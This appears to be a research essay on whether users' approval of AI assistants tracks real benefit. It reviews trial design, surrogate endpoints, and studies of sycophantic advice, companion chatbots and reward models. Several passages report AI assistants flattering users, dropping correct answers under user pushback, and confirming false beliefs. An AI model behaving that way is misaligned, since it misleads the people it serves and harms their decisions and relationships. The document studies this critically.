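### Choosing the outcome

| Outcome | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final belief | The user answers a factual question after the conversation | She may have known the answer already |
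| Quality of finished work | Graders score her essay without knowing which assistant she used | She may have learned nothing from it |
| Unaided performance later | She takes a test a month later, without the assistant | She may never need to do the task alone |
| Health or wellbeing | She fills in the same questionnaire before and after | Much else affects it, so small effects are hard to detect |
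| Her own later judgement | Six months on, she says whether she is glad she took the advice | She may have been lucky, or may not want to admit a mistake |
| Fit with her values | She says what matters to her, and the evaluator later compares her decision with it | Her values may have changed in the meantime |

These outcomes can conflict. An assistant that writes a student's essay may improve the essay but leave her less able to write the next one herself. Which result matters more depends on why the user wanted help. Someone who needs a cover letter by noon probably doesn't care whether she could write it alone.

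The assistant also has to be able to affect the outcome. Naveed and Fain (2026) studied four versions of an assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using a language model to score participants' emails from 0 to 5. They acknowledge that the emails may have been too easy to write for the scores to show differences between the versions.

Whether a response fits a person's values is the hardest outcome to measure, but sometimes the most important. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she has an assistant write her public comment on a plan to clear it. The comment could be well written and still misstate her position. Some real users in the study sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", which a grader who scored only the writing would have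 missed.

The choice of outcome depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the theories into three families, a classification that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits to Derek Parfit. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count, desire theorists think people benefit from getting what they want, and objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whatever they feel about them. Suppose an assistant's praise convinces a man that his dull novel is a masterpiece, and he enjoys this belief for the rest of his life. A hedonist would say the praise did him good. A desire theorist would say it didn't give him what he wanted if he wanted to write a good novel. An objective-list theorist who values knowledge would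 say he lost something even if he never cared about the truth. Evaluators don't have to settle this disagreement. They can start with outcomes that all three theories usually count as harm, such as someone losing her savings, and report the contested ones separately.

### The charge of paternalism

Suppose a developer withdraws a version of an assistant that praises users' business plans, because its users keep losing money. One user, the owner of a dog-grooming business, had tried both this version and another, and preferred the one that praised her plan. She is a competent adult, and she might reasonably ask why an evaluator's view of what is good for her should override her own.

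The objection can apply even when evaluators do know best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains that a person's good may include being free to make her own decisions. If so, overruling her would harm her in a way that records of her savings could not show. John Stuart Mill wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". Followers of Kant often object to interference even when it benefits the person, because it treats her as a means to her own good.

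This argument is strong against evaluators who decide for themselves that users need blunter answers or less time online, but much weaker against those who ask a user beforehand what she hopes to achieve and later check whether she achieved it. If she wants a business that can support her, an assistant that encourages her to buy a useless van has failed by her own standard. Philosophers distinguish interfering with someone's means, when these would defeat her own ends, from interfering with the ends themselves. Checking an assistant against her stated goal interferes with neither, because she can still buy the van.

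Leaving her choice alone can also interfere with her autonomy. The encyclopedia lists withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of such interference. She asked for comments on her plan, so an assistant that praises the plan but leaves out the multiplication arguably respects her less than one that includes it.

Judging benefit by users' own goals has limits. If a user says she wants only encouragement, the evaluator has to count encouragement as a success. Developers still have to choose a default for users who haven't been asked about their goals. An assistant could also change what a user endorses, for instance by telling her for months that her friends don't understand her, until she is sincerely content without them. Evaluators should therefore record people's goals before they use the assistant and ask again afterwards, to avoid mistaking a change in goals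 for success.

### Impulsive and considered preferences

People often do things they wish they didn't, so their choices don't always show what they want, contrary to what the paternalism objection assumes. A guest at a party may empty a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host won't refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of online platforms.

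In the model, a user views a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, her impulsive self continues to the next one with probability *p*, whether or not she wants to. Otherwise, her considered self decides whether to stay. It still wants more with probability *q* after each item. Until it has had enough, each item is worth *v* on average, and after that, further items are worth nothing to it. With every item, she also gives up *W*, the value of what she could have done instead.

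The considered self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*). Therefore

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The table uses *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Version | *q* | *p* | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
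| Harder to stop | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third versions both double the length of a session, but the second doubles the benefit and the third halves it. An A/B test that recorded only session length couldn't distinguish them. Recording return visits might not help either, because the user of the third version still gains something from each visit and keeps coming back. If *p* rises above 0.8, her benefit becomes negative and she decides on reflection to stop opening the app, so the developer would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

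Sessions can also grow longer without impulsive behaviour if users need more items to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spreads an answer over five messages would also lengthen the session.

Asking people how much time they wanted to spend can separate these cases. A user of the third version would say she wanted two items and looked at four. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted use, since someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use. They suggest checking whether changes that increase engagement also increase the satisfaction users report in surveys.

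For AI assistants, the timing of such a survey matters. A user who has just been praised may press thumbs-up on impulse, so her answer the next day is probably better evidence of her considered view. The model also assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, which is an ethical judgement that no record of behaviour could confirm.

### Two assistants

Even a survey that measures satisfaction perfectly may not show which assistant is better for people. Suppose two assistants give advice on business plans, and a user counts as helped if she finds the main flaw in her plan before spending money. Assistant A gives honest criticism and assistant B flatters.

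| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users it helps | 60% | 50% |
| Satisfied, among those it helps | 90% | 95% |
| Satisfied, among the rest | 40% | 75% |
| Satisfied overall | 70% | 85% |
| Helped, among satisfied users | 77% | 56% |
| Helped, among dissatisfied users | 20% | 17% |

Of every 100 people who use A, 70 are satisfied. A helped 54 of them (77 per cent) and did not help the other 16. It helped only 6 of the 30 dissatisfied users.

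A developer who studied A's users would conclude that satisfaction is a good sign of benefit. If the developer applied A's percentages to B's satisfaction rate, they would predict that B helps about 69 per cent of its users (0.85 × 77 + 0.15 × 20), but it helps 50 per cent. Replacing A with B raises satisfaction by 15 points and lowers benefit by 10.

Pooling data from both assistants wouldn't reveal the problem. If they have equal numbers of users, 65 per cent of satisfied users and 19 per cent of dissatisfied users received help, so satisfaction is useful for guessing which users were helped. It can still mislead a choice between the assistants, because B satisfies many people without helping them. A correlation across users therefore can't validate satisfaction as a metric for deciding which version to release.

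### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because measuring how a treatment affects survival can take many years. They often use a surrogate endpoint instead, which is an earlier result that stands in for the one that matters. One drug reduced irregular heartbeats, which were more common among people who later died of heart problems. But *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that later trials found the drug increased deaths from heart problems. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and assistant B is an example of it.

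*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two conditions a surrogate should meet. At the individual level, patients who do better on the surrogate should also do better on the final outcome. At the trial level, a treatment's effect on the surrogate should predict its effect on the final outcome. Researchers can check the first condition in any group of patients, but checking the second requires several randomised trials.

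Some breast cancer patients who take drugs before surgery have no detectable cancer left by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with this response had less than half the rate of later relapse, death and similar events as other patients. But how much a treatment changed the response rate explained only 3 per cent of the variation between trials in how much it changed the rate of later events. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 25 per cent, but even that would make the response a poor basis for choosing a drug.

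Other surrogates do work. In eight trials of drugs for another group of breast cancer patients, the effect on survival without disease explained 85 per cent of the variation in the effect on overall survival. Using that surrogate could roughly halve the wait for results. Satisfaction could also be a good surrogate for some kinds of benefit, but this needs to be tested.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can fail at the trial level, and all of them could apply to assistants:

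- **Other effects of the treatment.** A drug may improve the surrogate but also be toxic. Flattery may please a user but also discourage her from checking her plan.
- **Shared causes.** Patients with milder disease do better on both measures, whichever drug they take. Users with easy questions are more likely to get good answers and to be satisfied, whichever assistant they use.
- **Reactions to the surrogate.** Doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor response, which can cancel out the difference between two drugs. A user annoyed by criticism may ask her accountant for a second opinion, while a flattered user asks nobody.

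Software companies can use their old A/B tests to test a surrogate at the trial level. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how to find quick measures whose changes predicted changes in the long-term outcome. However, even if two groups get identical assistants, one may by chance have easier questions, which will give it both higher satisfaction and better outcomes. Over many tests, the two measures will seem correlated even if no version had any effect. Developers can remove this false correlation by randomly splitting the users in each test, then comparing the effect on satisfaction in one half with the effect on benefit in the other.

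According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed that short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time.

This agreement is only mildly reassuring for developers of assistants. The long-term outcomes were mostly business results, such as how many people still used the product, so the agreement doesn't show that either measure tracks benefit. The experts also found reversals more common when a change affected the quality of content. For example, when Facebook began sending people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Making an assistant more or less flattering seems closer to a change in content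 quality than to a new layout.

Most of the experts also agreed that a surrogate works only for the kind of change it has been tested on. One gave the example of a company that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and so starts sending users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. Similarly, satisfaction may have tracked benefit in past tests of more accurate answers, but that wouldn't show that it does so when answers are made more flattering.

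### Running the test

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study whose design others could adapt. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Over three weeks, those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day and answered questions after each conversation, each week and at the end.

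An evaluator should randomly assign people to versions of the assistant that differ only in the behaviour under test. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three assistants the same instructions on tone and formatting, then checked that participants noticed the intended difference. Because Naveed and Fain's instructions changed warmth along with agreement, the researchers can't tell which affected people's ratings. An evaluator could separate the two effects with four versions: warm and agreeable, warm and independent, cool and agreeable, and cool and independent. Each person should keep the same version throughout, because the effects of one conversation may carry over to the next.

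The test should measure approval and outcome in the same people, on the same task. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on benchmark questions and approval in discussions of public policy. As they acknowledge, this design can't establish whether people would prefer a less accurate answer to a more accurate one. Rating an answer might make people think harder about it, so the evaluator could ask only a random part of each group for ratings and see whether the outcomes differ.

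The test needs a later measurement, and the right delay depends on when the consequences appear. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) collected ratings on the day of the session and followed people up a week later, which suits a study of short-term distress. A test involving a business plan might need to wait a year. But long studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot app Character.AI, and only 439 answered again about a year later. Its statistical correction for the missing people depends on assumptions about why they left.

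Missing follow-up answers can reverse a result. Suppose assistant A helps 60 of every 100 users and assistant B helps 50. Everyone who used A answers the follow-up, but half of those whom B failed to help do not, perhaps because they are embarrassed. For every 50 people B helped who answer, only 25 it didn't help would answer, so B would seem to help 67 per cent of users, more than A's 60 per cent. Evaluators should therefore budget for following up with everyone they assigned to an assistant, including people who stopped using it.

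**The test needs a group without AI** because the better of two assistants can still be worse than none. If 55 per cent of people without an assistant would find the flaw in their plan, compared with 60 per cent of those using A and 50 per cent of those using B, then A adds 5 percentage points and B takes away 5. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that little research on chatbots and mental health compares using AI with not using it.

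What the comparison group does affects what the results mean. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to the companion chatbot Replika and others played word games on a similar-looking site, so any difference between the groups would be due to the chatbot rather than to having a new daily activity. An AI business adviser would be better compared with a search engine or a friend, since people would otherwise turn to those.

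An evaluator needs about 390 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in benefit from 60 to 50 per cent, and about 1,530 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 55 per cent. A small study that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a serious harm. Before the study begins, the evaluator should write down how large a loss of benefit would stop a release, regardless of user approval. Otherwise, they will be tempted to call the loss small after seeing how much users liked the new version.

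The test should check subgroups, because an average can hide opposite effects on different people. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) describes how a streaming service could increase viewing among loyal subscribers while slightly reducing it among those close to cancelling. Total viewing would rise, but the service would lose subscribers. With an assistant, flattery might have little effect on people who have friends to correct them and much more on people who don't. The evaluator should choose a few such groups in advance, because checking 20 independent groups at the 5 per cent significance level gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one significant effect when none exists.

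A single test can show whether one change moved satisfaction and benefit in the same direction. Before relying on satisfaction for future releases, a developer would need to repeat the test with other changes of the same kind. Sigerson and colleagues think even a few long experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate, and that nothing fully replaces them.

### What logs can add

Logs of ordinary use cover far more conversations than any trial. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations and found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. At that rate, the 12,766 conversations across Ibrahim and colleagues' studies would include fewer than 13 such cases, while the logs could include over a thousand. Researchers also can't ethically recruit people in crisis for a trial and give them an assistant designed to make things worse. They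 can use logs to learn which harms to look for and where, such as in conversations about relationships or health.

Researchers usually can't tell from logs what caused a pattern. Among conversations that users had sent feedback on, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. New Claude models came out during that time, but the mix of people sending feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust the assistant with more personal matters. Sharma and colleagues draw no conclusion about any particular model.

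Logs also don't normally record what users did next. The higher thumbs-up rate in conversations with potential for harm could mean that users liked something that was bad for them. It could also reflect what the researchers call a robust human desire to defer, which some users might still endorse a year later. Following up a random sample of users, with their consent, would help distinguish these explanations. The developer would still have to randomise the assistant's behaviour to find out whether it caused the outcome.

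## Approval and benefit in advice, opinion and companionship

Several research groups have tested whether satisfaction tracks benefit by giving some people a more agreeable assistant than others got, then measuring how much people liked the assistant and how it affected their judgements, choices or relationships. The results seem to conflict, but the alternatives to the agreeable assistant differed considerably between studies.

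### Advice about conflicts

For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discuss it with GPT-4o. According to their 2025 preprint, one version of the assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. After eight rounds of conversation, participants rated the assistant and said how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

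In two further experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined they had written a real Reddit post about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the author to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the author's side or agreed with the Reddit users. The table shows the effect of siding with the author in each experiment, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Own conflict | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment |
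|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +1.03 | +2.07 | +1.55 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −1.34 | −1.04 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.46 | +0.64 | +0.90 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.61 | +0.83 | +0.96 |

People gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to make amends. If being less willing to do so is harmful, a developer who used those ratings to choose between versions of the advice would choose the worse one.

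Reluctance to apologise is probably harmful in the imagined conflicts, where Reddit users had agreed that the post's author was at fault. In the real conflicts, nobody independently judged who was at fault. A woman who refuses to lend her brother money for the fourth time may have nothing to apologise for, and an assistant that persuades her to apologise could leave her worse off.

The experiments also measured intentions rather than behaviour, and only just after the conversation. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received the critical advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received the agreeable advice.

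A bigger limitation is that one version always approved of the user and the other always disapproved. The difference in results could arise because approval made people stubborn, because disapproval made them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving assistant. But blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, and if people hear neutral replies as approval, the two assistants may have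 had similar effects.

The second experiment with imagined conflicts also tested whether it mattered who people thought had written the advice. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. These participants rated the quality of the advice 0.64 points higher than the others did. The label had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Reminding users that they are talking to an AI might therefore lower an assistant's ratings without making its flattery less persuasive.

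### Three weeks of agreeable advice

A single conversation can't show whether agreeable advice affects people's relationships over time. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants had 12 conversations about situations where they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because unearned agreement could do real damage. After the neutral assistant drafted its replies, a language model then removed any validating language.

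People liked the sycophantic assistant more. Compared with the neutral group, its users found their conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the assistant kept no memory between conversations.

The effects outside the conversations were small. The sycophantic and neutral groups differed on one of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group. The groups did not clearly differ in how understood they felt by other people, in intellectual humility, or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. They also did not differ in emotional wellbeing.

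A drop in satisfaction with real-world social interactions has attracted the most concern. The sycophantic group averaged 5.51 out of 7 and the neutral group 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time. The groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

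The researchers listed social satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure, and they tested many outcomes, so someone should repeat the study before developers rely on this finding. The comparison also can't show whether the sycophantic group was less satisfied than people who used no assistant. But a small effect could matter across hundreds of millions of users, and three weeks is a short time.

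Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because the sycophantic assistant made them feel almost as understood as their friends did. The gap between feeling understood by people and by the assistant was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group, and this difference statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. However, the researchers controlled only which assistant people used, so something else could explain the link between the gap and satisfaction. For example, someone who was having a bad month with her friends might report both a smaller gap and lower satisfaction, whichever assistant she had.

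In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three assistants, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say it was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

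These people may not have been mistaken, because feeling understood has value in itself. But it isn't mainly what people say they want from an AI. The researchers asked 228 people what support they would value in a personal situation. Participants rated emotional support as much more important from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both.

The wording of a rating question could therefore determine which assistant is rated higher. In another experiment, with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for making people feel validated. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. A single thumbs button combines these judgements, so a developer can't tell whether a more popular version gives better advice or only more comfort.

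### Accuracy, opinions and writing

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The baseline version had no instructions about how to behave towards the user.

All four versions were about equally accurate on ordinary knowledge questions. The researchers then tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. The objective version finished with 81.9 per cent of answers correct, the baseline with 59.6, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7 and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7. The strongly sycophantic version's score is unsurprising because it was instructed to move towards the user's view whenever the user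 pushed back. The baseline's result is more worrying because it had no such instruction.

In a separate study, 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version 0.64 points lower than the baseline for satisfaction on a five-point scale, 0.78 lower for respect and 0.52 lower for trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions on satisfaction and respect.

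This half of the evidence supports the worry about approval, since a developer who released the version with the best ratings would have rejected the one that best withstood pressure. The rest limits that worry, because neither sycophantic version got clearly better ratings than the baseline. A developer following the ratings would have had no reason to make the model more sycophantic than it already was.

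The researchers also found no clear harm to users from the more agreeable versions. People changed their opinion in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They became less confident in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 4 per cent of those with the baseline. But we can't call that a benefit, because the questions had no correct answers and some people may have had good reason to be confident.

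In the writing study, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. Quality rose by an average of 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. This is weak evidence that the versions were equally helpful, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the objective version and the baseline runs from −0.13 to +0.18 points. The objective version could have added an improvement more than half as large as the average gain.

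### When people liked extra flattery less

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that approval can fall when an assistant becomes more sycophantic. They gave 1,510 people in the United States ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to divide money with a stranger, how much to invest in shares, or how much tax someone owes. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay.

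For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers checked whether the conversation widened or narrowed the gap between the final choices of people who had started with opposite leanings.

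The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the experiment's measures. It flattered people, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported their initial leaning. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart, but it brought their choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably because the other 38 per cent of the considerations included things people hadn't thought of. For example, someone estimating a tax bill might hear that her first guess was sensible and still learn how tax bands work.

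A person's first leaning may be right, so moving away from it is not necessarily a benefit. But on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. This is modest evidence that an assistant can help people even when it flatters them.

The more sycophantic chatbot did less than the ordinary one to bring choices together, although it didn't push them further apart than deciding alone. People found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, but the evidence for this was weaker. A developer choosing by these ratings would therefore have picked the ordinary chatbot, which did more to challenge people's first impressions.

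The kind of decision may partly explain the contrast with advice about conflicts. Participants who wanted a bonus for a correct tax estimate had good reason to want information, and their self-respect was barely at stake. Someone asking whether she treated a friend badly may want to hear that she didn't.

### What the agreeable assistant is compared with

The choice of comparison is at least as important. The table arranges the results by what each agreeable assistant was up against.

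| Study | More agreeable version | Less agreeable version | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approves of what the user did | Disapproves of it | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary assistant | Objective | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirms the user's views | Neutral, with validation removed | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly sycophantic | Ordinary assistant | No clear difference |
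| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra sycophantic | Ordinary assistant | Less agreeable |

People consistently preferred agreement to criticism or deliberate neutrality, but they did not consistently prefer more agreement than ordinary assistants already provide. One explanation is that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of current assistants, then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest a similar explanation. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as average, with no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models.

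If this is right, developers who follow ratings won't necessarily make assistants ever more flattering. But they may find it hard to make them less flattering, because any move towards independent judgement would lower users' approval. Developers would also see little sign of a problem in ratings of their current product.

The evidence for this explanation comes from different tasks, models and instructions, and no single experiment covered the whole range. An experiment could test it by giving people five versions of one assistant, from severe to fawning, for both personal conflicts and practical decisions. People may well prefer more agreement for conflicts than for practical decisions.

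Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both warmth and agreement, but Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in their first experiment with imagined conflicts. They found that a friendly style didn't change the effect of agreement on people's judgements. Developers may therefore be able to make an assistant warmer without making it agree more, but the warmth wouldn't make its agreement less harmful.

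### Ratings of real conversations

In their study of real Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues call a user situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning the chance of a conversation having one of these effects. They compare it to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and largely shapes how she understands her illness. The doctor could therefore disempower her, but whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interests.

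Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. An assistant failing to correct a minor factual error counts as mild, a user regularly asking it questions such as whether she is a good person counts as moderate, and an assistant confirming a user's belief in a government plot against her counts as severe. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Rating a moderate case as mild would still count as agreement, even though it would exclude the case from the group the researchers analysed.

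In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three kinds of potential and consistent across subjects, so it isn't just that people who ask about relationships give more positive ratings than people who ask about code.

The ratings look different where the transcript shows signs that harm occurred. Thumbs-up rates were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own.

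This difference is partly built into the measurements. The researchers often identified the second group by expressions of regret, and users who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Thumbs ratings can therefore reveal harm only if users have noticed it by the time they rate, which excludes deceptions they still believe.

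The higher ratings might also reflect the desire to defer mentioned earlier, which Sharma and colleagues point out isn't necessarily harmful. A user who hates writing difficult messages might have Claude draft everything she sends to her landlord. She might be glad of the help and never regret it. Even if her conversations count as having potential for harm, her thumbs-up accurately reflects a good result.

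Self-selection could produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of users were satisfied, but only half of the ratings were thumbs-up because dissatisfied users left ratings more often. If satisfied users were twice as likely to press thumbs-up after a flagged conversation, perhaps out of gratitude for emotional support, the thumbs-up share would rise to 67 per cent without anyone being more satisfied.

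The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to think for themselves, so the ratings can't show that users prefer being disempowered.

### Whether a reward model shares the preference

A reward model trained on people's choices could learn to favour such responses. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, such as ones in which the user asks what to do. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times, then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring response from samples of increasing size.

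The share of disempowering responses among the reward model's picks hardly changed as it had more responses to choose from. The share would have risen if the model favoured such responses and fallen if it penalised them. When a reward model's scores are unrelated to a property, its top choice has that property about as often as a response picked at random, so if 40 per cent of the responses were disempowering, about 40 per cent of the picks would be too.

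The reward model did better than the thumbs data might suggest, since it didn't show the strong preference that the raw ratings seem to contain. But it offered little protection, so a developer who wants an assistant to help users reach their own judgements would have to reward that separately.

The test is limited by its artificial prompts and by inconsistency in the model that classified the responses. That model sometimes classified two responses with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A reward model might reasonably score both the same, which would make it look less sensitive to disempowerment than it is.

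### Companionship

People often use companion chatbots for the conversation itself. If they enjoy it, that is arguably a benefit, so researchers usually look for harm in users' loneliness or their relationships with other people.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial described earlier, assigned 183 participants to use Replika or play word games daily for 21 days. It found neither harm nor benefit on average, with no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or human relationships. In the chatbot group, people who wanted social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

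The trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect. If the groups were equal in size, it had about a 27 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the drop in social satisfaction in the three-week trial of sycophantic advice.

Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, which counts against the idea that companion chatbots are uniquely addictive. It is also another reason not to treat return visits as evidence of benefit.

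OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang et al., 2025). Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice, while participants largely decided how long to spend, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Phang and colleagues also analysed logs of ordinary ChatGPT use and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. An average over all users could therefore hide effects on those users.

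Sharma and colleagues cite two other trials, both from 2025, that studied the psychological effects of sustained use. These also found no discernible long-term improvement in psychosocial health or wellbeing. The title of one summarises its result: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Following advice is a strong form of approval, yet it did not predict a lasting gain in wellbeing.

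*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long survey of Character.AI users, gives more cause for concern. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, and that less interaction with people accounted for the connection. Of the 439 people who answered again, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The analysis counted their use as zero, but leaving them out gave similar results.

About three-quarters of those who answered were therefore still using chatbots. A company that treats retention as a sign of benefit would find this encouraging, but people who had lost interest in chatbots were probably less likely to answer the survey.

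The survey doesn't show whether chatbot companionship caused the lower wellbeing. Someone whose closest friend moves away may see fewer people, feel worse and spend more time with a chatbot, even if the chatbot has no effect on her. The Replika trial avoided this problem by assigning people at random, but it lasted only three weeks, and its participants had not sought out a companion as Character.AI's users had.

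Both results could be correct if companion chatbots have little effect on most people but harm some of those who choose to rely on them long term. To test this, researchers could recruit established users and ask a random half to stop for a month or two. If those who stopped began to see more of other people and felt better, that would be good evidence of harm. If they only felt lonelier, the chatbot was probably helping them, at least in the short term.

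## Approval and benefit in work, study and health

People who use an assistant for work or study, unlike many users of companion chatbots, usually want something others can measure, such as working code or a better exam mark. A few studies have compared these users' opinions of the assistant's help with their results.

### Programmers who thought AI saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7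 Sonnet.

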